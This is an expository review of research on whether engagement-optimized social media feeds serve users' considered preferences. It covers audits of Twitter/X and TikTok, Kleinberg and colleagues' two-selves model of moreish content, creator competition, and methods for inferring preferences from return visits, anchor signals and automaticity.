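Political attitudes raise a similar problem. Milli and colleagues asked participants how they felt about the other side just after they read each tweet. The 2020 experiments measured feelings about the parties in general, on average around six weeks in, and found effects of less than 0.03 standard deviations on hostility between the parties. A reaction to a tweet may wear off by then. Cunningham adds that changing one person's feed for six weeks, while her friends and family keep theirs, tests only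 a small part of social media's possible effect. He guesses that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times larger than the experiments would measure, though he thinks, based on other evidence, that social media is unlikely to be the main cause of American polarization.

Some evidence suggests that platforms could show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving posts with high out-group hostility lower in people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts. Likes and shares are only part of engagement, though, and people may still have spent less time on Twitter.

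### What people think platforms should amplify, and what they regret

Researchers can also ask what platforms should show people in general. In a survey that Milli and colleagues cite, Rathje and colleagues found that American adults believe social media platforms amplify content that is negative, emotional or hostile to out-groups, and think platforms should not do so. This fits the ratings of ranked political tweets.

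It fits the simulated timeline less well. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted, the attacks on the other side stayed. People who say that platforms should not amplify hostility may mostly mean hostility aimed at them, but this is a guess, because different people took part in the two studies. Still, a platform that asked users "should we amplify this?" would probably end up with a different feed from one that asked "do you want to see this?"

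People can also regret what they chose to view. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described something similar in 2018, writing that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the platform's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Similarly, in an internal Facebook survey, users rated the posts with the widest reach "bad for the world" more often than average.

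These answers are about posts, though, and disliking a post is not the same as regretting the time spent on it. Participants in the Twitter audit answered questions about individual tweets, not about whether they wished they had spent less time on the platform. The time figures from the 2020 experiments also don't show whether people missed the 20% of Facebook time they lost or were glad to spend less time there. Experiments with self-imposed limits come closer to showing whether people regret the time they spend.

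### Whether the findings describe current feeds

The Twitter audit is more than three years old. Twitter's formula used ten kinds of predicted engagement in April 2023, and the description X published in May 2026 lists fifteen. The closest thing to an update is a second audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from September and October 2024.

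Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They asked participants about their values rather than about individual posts, using a standard psychological list of 19 values that includes caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A language model labeled the values expressed in posts from each participant's feeds. For each value, the researchers estimated whether expressing it made a post from a followed account more or less likely to appear in the "For You" feed. Because the estimates covered only followed accounts, they could not be affected by unfamiliar authors, who complicate the 2023 comparison.

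Researchers compared ordered lists of values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when they are in opposite orders and 0 when they are unrelated. Participants' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tend to follow accounts that share their priorities. The correlation between participants' values and those that X's ranking promoted was −0.15. X tended to promote posts about security, tradition and following rules, and to demote posts about caring and dependability.

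The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, at −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the figure was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans. Participants in both parties believed the feed was closer to their values than it was, which suggests that people can't easily detect this kind of mismatch while scrolling.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. The posts that participants liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to argue. A document that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a formula with those weights could treat an argument as strong evidence that the user wants more posts like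 the one they argued with.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had 961 labeled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 replies split between two parties. The researchers say the mechanism needs causal tests and more data.

Values also measure stated preference less directly than the 2023 question did, since someone who ranks caring first and security near the bottom may still want to read about a crime in her city. The ranking coefficients come from regressions pooled over many users, so they describe how X's feed tends to behave rather than how well it serves any one person. Even so, the 2024 results are consistent with the 2023 ones and suggest that the gap persisted through Twitter's first years as X. Neither study covers the system X described in 2026.

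The increase in engagement has also held up in more recent research. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched some X users from chronological to ranked feeds, and others from ranked to chronological. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that nearly 5,000 Americans took part for seven weeks in 2023, and that engagement rose among those switched to the ranked feed. Their political views also moved to the right, while turning the ranking off had no comparable effect.

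Nature Asia (2026) reports that users given a ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, while switching people to a chronological feed did little to change whom they followed. A chronological feed can therefore reflect past ranking for a long time. Milli and colleagues had raised this possibility about their own study. If Twitter's algorithm had already influenced whom participants followed, the chronological timeline did not reflect only their deliberate choices, and the audit may have understated the effects of ranking.

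Most audits of TikTok use simulated accounts. In a typical example, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), accounts search for a topic, watch 25 videos about it and then scroll the "For You" page for 15 days while the researchers record what appears. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) uses simulated accounts to test whether controls such as "Not Interested" change the feed. These methods can show how TikTok responds to behavior, but not whether people want the videos it recommends, because simulated accounts have no wishes. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) also warns that findings from such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date, and notes a lack of audits of Instagram and YouTube Shorts.

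*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) asked TikTok users to rate the quality of the videos in their sessions, then compared each session with the person's viewing history. People gave higher ratings to sessions that differed more from what they had watched before. This suggests that past viewing is an incomplete guide to what people will say they enjoyed. It doesn't establish that TikTok ranks against its users' wishes, since the unfamiliar sessions may have been better for other reasons, and TikTok itself may have chosen them well.

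## When does more engagement leave a user worse off?

A drop in time spent, like the one on Facebook's chronological feeds, doesn't show whether people are worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the same change in time spent can go with either a gain or a loss for the user. They assume that the platform aims only to make its users happy, not to sell advertising or make a profit, so any harm in the model comes from treating long sessions as a sign of satisfaction.

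### One session, two selves

A user goes through a stream of items, such as videos, one at a time. Her impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability *p*, the item appeals to her impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay.

After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability *q*. Otherwise, it gets nothing more from the session. While it is interested, an item is worth *v* on average. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, which is worth *W* to her. An item's average net value to her is therefore *v* − *W* while her reflective self is interested and −*W* afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the *moreishness* of the content, after the British word for food that makes people want more, and *q* its *span*.

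The session therefore has a part she wants and, after it, an overrun. Since each item has a 1 − *q* chance of being the last one she wants, the wanted part has 1/(1−*q*) items on average. She then leaves as soon as an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. The chance of at least one extra item is *p*, the chance of at least two is *p*², and so on. These add up to *p*/(1−*p*) extra items on average, which gives:

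expected session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

She gains *v* − *W* on each wanted item and loses *W* on each extra one:

expected utility = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

The user's reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that she will probably stay longer than she wants to. If she expects negative utility, she doesn't visit, and engagement and utility are both zero.

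### Two ways to get a session of 20 items

Let *W* = 1 and *v* = 2, so that a wanted item is worth twice the time it takes.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 10/11 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| Longer span | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

A platform that measures session length records 20 items in both of the last two rows. The user gets twice as much from her visit as she did at the start in one case and zero in the other, meaning she is no better off than if the app didn't exist.

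If *p* rises above 10/11, she stops visiting. The platform would have seen her sessions grow from 10 items to 14 to 20 and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users of social media who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

The model can also describe someone who avoids an app but spends a long time on it whenever she opens it. Suppose *p* is 10/11 and the value of her other options, *W*, varies from day to day. On a busy day when *W* is 1.1, a visit would leave her 2 units worse off, so she stays away. On a dull evening when *W* is 0.8, it would leave her 4 units better off, so she opens the app and goes through 20 items on average.

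When a platform can change only *p*, maximizing engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. As long as she gains something from visiting, the platform can make its content slightly more moreish, and she will stay longer and keep coming back. Session length therefore peaks when her gain reaches zero.

### When pull and pleasure rise together

Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* = 2 + *p*, so that more moreish items are more valuable, and keep *q* = 0.9 and *W* = 1. The user's utility rises from 10 at *p* = 0 to a peak of about 14.7 at *p* = 0.68, while her sessions grow from 10 items to about 12. Her utility then falls, returning to 10 at *p* = 0.9, where her sessions last 19 items. A platform that maximizes session length would raise *p* to about 0.95, where sessions last 29.5 items and utility is zero.

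On this path, the user becomes better off as sessions lengthen to about 12 items and worse off as they lengthen further. Session length rises throughout, so it can't be used to find the turning point. She benefits at first only if value rises fast enough. With these numbers, if *v* rose by less than 0.1 for each unit of *p*, any increase in moreishness would hurt her.

Kleinberg and colleagues use the term *content manifold* for the set of combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* that a platform can reach by changing what it shows. The platform can't observe these three numbers, only features of its content, such as topic or format, and how long people stay. When it tests a change, it moves to another point on the manifold without knowing in which direction. If the content is like salad, changes that lengthen sessions also make users happier, but if it is like potato chips, they make users less happy.

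A platform that mixes several kinds of content gets the weighted average of their *p*, *q* and *v*, so its feed can include a lot of content that people would not visit for on its own. Suppose some videos have *p* = 0 and others have *p* = 0.95, and both kinds otherwise match the starting row of the table. A feed of only the moreish videos would leave the user 9 units worse off per visit, so she would stay away. In a mixture, they could make up about 96% of the feed before she stopped visiting.

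The averaging rule also applies to reminders to take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, because it is unlikely to satisfy anyone's interest. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder with *p* = 0, *v* = 0 and *q* = 1. For the user at *p* = 10/11, sessions shrink from 20 items to 15.6 and utility rises from 0 to 4.4. For the user at *p* = 0, who had no trouble leaving, utility falls from 10 to 8.9 because the reminders waste her time. Autoplay probably has the opposite effect, since it raises *p* without changing the videos. How well either feature works depends on the content around it.

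### Long sessions without an impulsive self

Engagement can also be misleading even when people have perfect self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. They give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. In the worked example, suppose *p* = 0, *q* = 0.95 and *v* = 1.2. The user watches 20 videos and gains 4, when she could have watched 10 better ones and gained 10. She doesn't regret any single video, because each was worth slightly more than her time.

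*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for users who have no inner conflict. They choose the best option available, whether it is recommended or outside the platform. Most prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content, but the system starts without information about who belongs to which group. Optimizing for engagement can then cause large losses of utility. If the platform is patient enough, it can avoid nearly all of the loss, and keep nearly all the engagement, by recommending some riskier niche items alongside the popular ones. Poor recommendations are therefore not in themselves evidence that people are giving in to temptation.

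Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximizing engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. If *p* never exceeds 0.1, every *v* is within 0.05 of 2, and the user's best session has 10 items, their formula limits her loss to about 1.2 units, compared with a utility of around 10. The condition on value is demanding, though, because platforms use recommenders largely on the assumption that some items are worth more to a user than others.

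### What the results depend on

All of these figures measure utility to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues count the overrun as pure loss, even though the user stays only because items keep appealing to her impulsive self. If each extra item were worth 0.5 to her, the moreish session of 20 items would leave her 5 units better off instead of 0. If extra items were worth more than *W*, longer sessions would always be better for her. The model assumes that the reflective self deserves this special status, but whether it does is a philosophical question.

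Users in the model don't need to know *p* or *q*, but they do need to judge correctly what a visit will be worth on average, which keeps their utility from falling below zero. If *p* is 0.95 but a user believes it is 0.8, she expects to gain 6 from each visit and instead loses 9, and she will keep visiting until she corrects her belief. So the model may understate the harm to people who misjudge their own habits, and they might drift away gradually instead of quitting at a clear threshold.

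The sudden loss of interest matters less to the results. In another version, each item is worth a constant fraction of the one before, so the reflective self tires gradually. Suppose the first item is worth 2, each later one is worth 90% of the previous one, and *W* is 1. With *p* = 0, the user watches 7 items and gains 3.4. With *p* = 0.8, she plans to leave at the first chance after 4 items but stays for 8 on average, and gains 2.6. With *p* = 0.9, she plans to leave at the first chance after 1 item but stays for 10 on average, and gains 0.5. In this example, as the content becomes more moreish, the user plans shorter visits but ends up making longer ones.

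Kleinberg and colleagues don't test the model on data. They cite studies, including the Quickflix one, as evidence that people have inconsistent preferences, but we can infer little about the size of *p* on a video feed from the small effect on DVD rentals in that study.

### Feeds that adapt to the user

The model also assumes a fixed pool of content from which each item is drawn independently. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this is reasonable if a session is short compared with the pool, though they acknowledge that items at the top of a ranking may differ from those further down. Real feeds also learn from what a user does. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies a version in which a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each item, her impulsive self decides for how long, and the algorithm infers what kind of user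 she is from her choices.

A user can then steer the feed by turning down tempting items, but each time she loses whatever enjoyment the item would have given her. Suppose a tempting item holds her for 20 minutes, while a more rewarding one, which she always accepts, holds her for 5. An algorithm that maximizes time will show her the tempting item unless she accepts it less than a quarter of the time. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon, meaning how far ahead she must plan for turning down tempting items to be worthwhile. Users who plan further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards their interests, and the rest end up with the feed that best serves the algorithm's objective.

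Other users' behavior also matters, because the algorithm starts from what is typical. A small signal of disinterest, such as an extra click, can shorten the critical horizon considerably. The signal has to take some effort, but it lets the user tell the algorithm what she dislikes without giving up the item.

Some evidence suggests that people try to steer their recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a music experiment in which participants who expected personalized recommendations listened to each song for less time and used likes and dislikes more. They seem to have given up some immediate enjoyment to give the system more feedback. The experiment supports Shirali's assumption that users think ahead, but it doesn't show that they think far enough ahead to succeed.

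Past use may also change how much someone enjoys or craves the next session. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out this habit formation, though they say it may play a major role in overconsumption. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) includes it in a model of short-video use, with separate terms for the initial benefit of watching, satiation, and the way past viewing reinforces present viewing. The paper estimates these terms by regression, which ties its model more closely to data than the two-selves model. But it derives utility from a recommendation model's estimated preference scores, so it can't show whether people who watch more are worse off.

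*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models how interest can decline during extended viewing and uses this to decide when to suggest a break. The goal is to sustain long-term engagement, so a well-timed break can also benefit the platform. In the two-selves model, a break helps the user of moreish content by shortening her session.

### Choosing from a menu

Many services offer a choice of items instead of a single stream. In Kleinberg and colleagues' extension, the user looks over several previews and immediately picks any that appeals to her impulsive self. If none does, her reflective self chooses the best one or leaves. If each preview has a 20% chance of tempting her, a menu of five has about a 67% chance of doing so, and a menu of ten about 89%. A longer menu also gives the reflective self better options, so some length is best for the user, but the length that maximizes engagement tends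 to be longer.

However, in one of their examples, a second option leaves the user better off even though she watches less. She wants exactly one item, and a longer menu is more likely to draw her into watching more, so she becomes pickier and leaves when both items are mediocre.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which item a user picks rather than how long she stays. Each item has an *enrichment* value, which is what she really wants from it, and a *temptation* value. She picks the item with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options always include something off the platform.

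As an invented example, suppose she puts a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Comedy | 5 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling on another app | 2 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

If her alternative is scrolling another app, a platform that recommends only the documentary will lose her to it, and she gets 2 units of enrichment. If the platform recommends the comedy, she gets 5. If her alternative is studying, the platform should recommend neither film, since either would draw her away from something more valuable. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and then watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

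Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to choose, in each round, the item that adds the most expected enrichment after allowing for what the user would otherwise do. The proof assumes the platform knows every enrichment and temptation value. They report that their method outperformed alternatives that ignore temptation, both in simulations and on film ratings from MovieLens, a movie recommendation site. Nobody can observe enrichment directly, so a test on past ratings relies on estimates of it and can't establish that real viewers would be better off.

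### When creators compete

So far the platform has chosen from existing content, but people also make content with the ranking formula in mind. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into quality, which raises both engagement and the user's utility, or into tricks such as clickbait, which raise engagement but lower her utility. Tricks take less effort to produce the same engagement. The platform shows each user the most engaging item she would still accept. In one version, quality is the span of the two-selves model and the trick is moreishness.

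In the worked example, a creator whose videos have *q* = 0.9 can raise *p* to 10/11 before the user leaves, for a session of 20 items. A creator who improves *q* to 0.95 can raise *p* to 20/21 and get 40 items. The platform recommends the second creator, but the user's utility is zero either way, because the better videos only make her willing to tolerate more moreishness. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike and tricks take resources to produce, creators who use more tricks also invest at least as much in quality.

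They also compare engagement ranking with picking at random from the items a user would accept. Random picks give creators no reason to invest in quality or tricks. If users are alike and get some benefit from content that took no effort, they are still better off with random picks, because competition among creators under engagement ranking removes that benefit. When users differ in how well they tolerate tricks, either method can be better for them. In that case, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators who each target a narrow group of users have less to gain from a wide audience and invest little in quality.

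A more surprising result is that making tricks harder lowers the quality of what users consume, at least when users are alike. Creators still have to match their rivals' engagement, so they put more of their effort into tricks and less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore improve quality by publishing their formulas, which would make the formulas easier to game. I am cautious about this advice because it depends on users turning down any content that isn't worth their time. If people misjudge what they will get, easier tricks could do them much more harm.

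Immorlica and colleagues checked whether quality and tricks are correlated, using answers that Milli and colleagues collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured tricks by how much anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by its number of likes. The rank correlation was 0.13 in ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones, and almost zero for nonpolitical tweets in chronological feeds. This is weak support, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality. People may like an angry tweet because they share the anger, which would produce the same correlation even if its author had put no effort into it.

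## Can a system work out considered preferences from behavior alone?

In the two-selves model, a session of 20 videos can leave a user much better off or no better off, and session length alone doesn't show which. A platform can also track whether she comes back next month, how many hours she stays away, which buttons she presses and how quickly she reacts to a post. Researchers have tried to infer considered preferences from each of these signals.

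### Waiting longer

The simplest method is to measure behavior for longer. If clickbait gradually drives people away, a short experiment will show the extra clicks but miss the departures. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who collected two cases where that would have been too short.

Facebook's ranking formula includes *quality terms*, scores for a post that don't depend on who sees it. The company randomly assigned some users to a feed with fewer of these terms. Removing the ones against clickbait and "ad farms" (pages that exist mainly to show advertising) had the biggest effect. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff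 Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues give its direction but not its size.

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdback group. A company that ended the test at three weeks would have dropped a change that eventually increased watch time. YouTube also reports that when it began ranking by watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first and retention later rose.

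These are the companies' own results, and a case where quality benefited the company is more likely to become public than one where it didn't. The results also don't establish how long a platform should wait for a reversal. YouTube's came within three months, while Facebook's came at some point between one month and two years. A platform can't run a two-year experiment on each of the hundreds of terms in its formula.

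In both cases, the idea for the change also came from outside the behavioral data. Someone at YouTube had to decide that trashy videos were worth demoting, and the company had to build a classifier to find them. The long experiment then tested the demotion by its effect on watch time. If people had never tired of these videos, the experiment would have counted against demoting them, regardless of what viewers thought of the time they had spent watching.

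### When people come back

In the two-selves model, the user either visits or stays away, so a visit shows only that she expects to gain something from it. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, treat returning as a matter of degree. Their title uses the psychologists' terms *System 1*, for quick and impulsive decisions, and *System 2*, for slow and deliberate ones. They assume that each visit makes another more likely in two ways. Moreish content creates a pull that fades quickly, and useful or satisfying content creates one that fades slowly. At any moment,

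return rate = *μ* + Σ (*m* · *a* · e^(−*as*) + *u* · *b* · e^(−*bs*))

The sum runs over past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. On average, the moreishness of a past visit triggers *m* further visits, and its utility triggers *u*. These two effects fade at rates *a* and *b* respectively, with *a* larger than *b*. The user's base rate, *μ*, covers visits that don't depend on earlier ones.

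In an invented example, time is measured in days, *a* = 4 and *b* = 1. An evening of gripping clips has *m* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.1, and an evening with a good documentary has *m* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.4. Each evening triggers half an extra visit on average, so a platform that only counted returns would rate them the same. Just after the session, the clips add 1.7 visits a day to the return rate and the documentary adds 0.8. A day later, the clips add 0.07 and the documentary adds 0.15. The method uses many such patterns to estimate which kinds of item produce the slow pull for this user, and it ranks by that alone.

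Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of values fits the pattern of visits, and that the estimates approach those values as data accumulate. The two pulls must fade at different rates, because if *a* equals *b*, the two terms merge and only the sum of *m* and *u* matters. Another condition, which they call crucial, is that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. Feeds that update after each visit would violate this condition.

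The method was tested only on visits simulated from the model itself. Estimates of the two preferences were very poor when the pulls of utility and moreishness faded at the same rate, and they stopped improving once moreishness faded four times as fast. Ranking by estimated utility reached the highest score possible in the simulation, while ranking by the two pulls combined got about half of that even when they conflicted only slightly. So the method can work if people behave as the model assumes.

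The test of fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. Fewer visits might be enough, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool data from users it suspects are very similar. But the platform would then need a way to tell whose considered preferences are alike.

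### Does coming back mean approval?

The proof establishes that a platform can separate a fast-fading pull from a slow-fading one, but it assumes that the slow one is utility. Suppose someone has opened the same app at breakfast for six years and no longer gets much from it. Her visits would appear in the model as a high base rate or a slow pull, and neither would indicate a problem. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addictive use out of their model and acknowledge that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They argue that return times should still be a better guide than engagement, because other studies find a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention. That is a reasonable claim about averages, but it is weaker than the proof might suggest.

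They also warn platforms against simply maximizing daily users. In their model, a platform can do this with moreish content alone, if users return before the pull of their last session has faded. Using the timing of returns as evidence of considered preferences is therefore different from trying to maximize the number of returns.

Other models don't include a separate impulsive pull. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, a user's rate of use rises when an item's effect on her is larger than a natural rate of decay, falls when it is smaller, and drops to zero if recommendations are regularly poor. In this model, every increase in use is therefore a sign that the recommendations were good.

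*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) cites randomized experiments in which people who were disconnected from social media ended up happier. If regular visits showed that people were better off with the platform, we would expect disconnection to make them less happy. The effect is an average, and some participants may well have missed the platform for good reasons. Researchers measured this effect by asking people how they felt, since usage data contain nothing about the happiness of someone who has left.

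Quitting is probably better evidence of a person's considered preferences than staying. Someone who leaves for good has usually concluded that the service isn't worth their time, whereas someone who stays may be satisfied, acting out of habit, or there only because their friends don't use anything else.

### One signal the designer trusts

A platform could look for an action that already has a clear meaning, rather than wait for people to leave. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter's notifications. They treat whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and estimate the probability that she does from everything she does with the item. The calculation needs an *anchor*, an action whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet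 they value.

An example with invented numbers shows how the "See less often" button can help estimate how often users value the notifications they click. Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications and users value half of them, which is also Milli and colleagues' starting assumption. Users press the button on 100 notifications, and we assume they press it only on ones they don't value. They therefore press it on 2% of the 5,000 unwanted notifications. Now suppose users clicked 1,000 notifications and pressed the button on 14 of those. At a rate of 2%, 14 presses imply about 700 unwanted notifications, so users valued only 30% of the ones they clicked. With 6 presses on the same number of clicks, the estimate would be 300 unwanted notifications, and users would have valued 70%.

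The flaw is that people often have to open a tweet before they can tell that they dislike it. Some of those 14 presses may have followed a click because clicking gave people the information they needed, and not because clicked tweets were worse. Milli and colleagues ran into this with three days of data on millions of users. Their initial estimate of a click's worth was 0.316, well below the 0.5 they had started from, as if clicking were a sign of not valuing the tweet. They then allowed for the possibility that clicking or opening a notification itself makes a press more likely, and the estimates changed a great deal:

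| Action | Estimated probability that the user valued the tweet, ignoring this link | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering for more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

In the corrected version, the button no longer determines what a click is worth, because the press rate among clicked notifications now reflects both value and information. The calculation instead compares notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. Milli and colleagues assume that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. If people click 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, then they click unwanted notifications 7% of the time and must click valued ones 13% of the time to average 10%. A click is therefore worth 13 / (13 + 7)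 = 0.65. The button still helps determine the worth of actions after a click, such as replying.

The method is weaker where a platform most needs it. Milli and colleagues point out that if the algorithm was built to win clicks, people may click its choices more for reasons other than value. For example, an algorithm that had learned to pick catchy wording would make clicks look more valuable.

The evidence that the estimates are right is also limited. Milli and colleagues checked whether the actions came out in a sensible order, and deliberately reported no engagement figures, since value is supposed to differ from engagement. They added the link between clicking and the button after the first results looked wrong, which was reasonable, but it means that the estimates partly reflect their own expectations. Their estimate for a reply is 0.932, although they note that people sometimes reply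 out of anger, and the later audit of X by Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people replied to matched their values much less well than the posts they liked. Milli and colleagues suggest checking the estimates against surveys of what users value, but didn't report doing so.

The anchor is a stated signal, so this method doesn't rely on behavior alone. The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means, and with this one it means something close to not being annoying. Someone might press the button on a tedious notification, but the subscriber who enjoyed her Thursday comedy and later wished she had watched the documentary would have no reason to press anything like it.

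Anchors that signal approval have problems too. The like is the obvious candidate, but Milli and colleagues point out that people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Researchers have to study why people press the button to find this out.

### How automatic was the action?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and the rest of the team behind the two-selves model, writing with the economist Jens Ludwig, call the general difficulty an *inversion problem*. A system needs to know a state of mind, such as whether someone likes a post, but records only behavior, so it has to infer the state of mind from the behavior. They compare this to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return gives a distance only to someone who knows how fast sound travels at the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Collecting more clicks doesn't make up for not knowing how people come to click, just as collecting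 more echoes wouldn't make up for not knowing the physics. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues likewise argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) that the problem isn't technological, since modern algorithms are already sophisticated and accurate.

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether automaticity, the degree to which people act without deliberate thought, affects group bias in algorithms. In a laboratory experiment, people chose films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested the participant's own group or a different one, and made some participants choose in a rush. Rushed participants favored recommendations from their own group, but the researchers report that the names didn't matter to participants who had time to think. If the names had carried information about taste in films,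 they should have mattered to both. A recommender trained on the rushed choices ranked films with more bias than one trained on the unhurried choices.

They then audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through fairly automatically, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose with more care. Users confirmed this difference when asked. News Feed ranked posts higher when users said they wanted to see them more, but at the same level of stated interest, it ranked posts by friends of another race lower. On average, posts from users' own group in the bottom quarter for stated interest ranked nearly as high as other-group posts in the next quarter up. People You May Know showed no detectable bias. The pattern was the same in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims.

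Participants may have told the researchers what sounded respectable. Agan and colleagues answer that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same wish to look good should have affected answers about potential friends, where no gap appeared. This is a fairly good answer, but the two algorithms differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, and failing to detect bias doesn't prove there is none.

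Their model gives one reason the algorithm can be worse than the people it learns from. Suppose a user has a 0.73 probability of clicking a post she values from her own group. If she discounts the value of other-group posts by 10% when she takes her time and by 50% when scrolling fast, her probability of clicking an equally valuable post from the other group falls to 0.71 and 0.62, respectively. A system trained on the fast clicks will estimate that she wants such posts less. It also averages over similar posts and similar users, so it can demote posts that nobody was biased against and show biased rankings to people who weren't biased.

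Measuring automaticity would detect only some conflicts between wants and shoulds. Someone who eats chips without noticing is acting automatically, but the subscriber may have spent ten minutes comparing the two films before picking the comedy against her own plan. She would have chosen slowly and might still regret it.

### Past the edge of the data

Since most platforms record several kinds of action, Kleinberg and Mullainathan propose comparing the more automatic ones with the more deliberate ones. If clicks and written comments favor the same posts, predicting considered preferences from clicks is probably safe. Where they differ, the system can identify the content for which clicks are a poor guide.

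Comparing more and less automatic actions can show where behavior departs from considered preferences, but not by how much. In an invented example, each action is scored for automaticity from 0 to 1. Users favor their own group by 12 points when they pause on a post (0.9), by 8 when they click (0.6) and by 4 when they write a comment (0.3). If this straight-line trend continued, the favoritism would reach zero for a fully deliberate choice, so all of it would come from automatic behavior. If the line flattened out below 0.3, perhaps 3 points would remain, and those would be part of what people want. Platforms don't record fully deliberate actions, so their data can't distinguish the two cases. Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that this extrapolation needs a mathematical theory of automaticity, and they know of no established technique for combining such theories with machine learning.

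They also recommend surveying a small sample of people to draw out their more deliberate judgments, then applying the results to similar users and items. In their example, a survey might find that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week while 18-year-old athletes mind much less, and a "smart" pantry could then stock their kitchens differently. This approach is practical, but it doesn't infer considered preferences from behavior alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add that nobody can measure "true" preferences, so they use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately.

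A partial correction can still help. People click the top search results partly because those results are at the top. Researchers measured this effect by tracking people's eyes, so the crucial measurement again came from outside the click record. Search engines that corrected for the effect produced better rankings, even with little information about what each searcher was thinking.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose a test that uses choices instead of survey answers. They define a person's mistake as the difference between what she chooses and what she would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. Recommenders allow for mistakes, but they implicitly rely on the mistakes of similar people in similar situations averaging out to zero. If everyone tends to choose a comedy by mistake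 on Thursday nights, the mistakes don't average out, and the recommender learns them as a taste.

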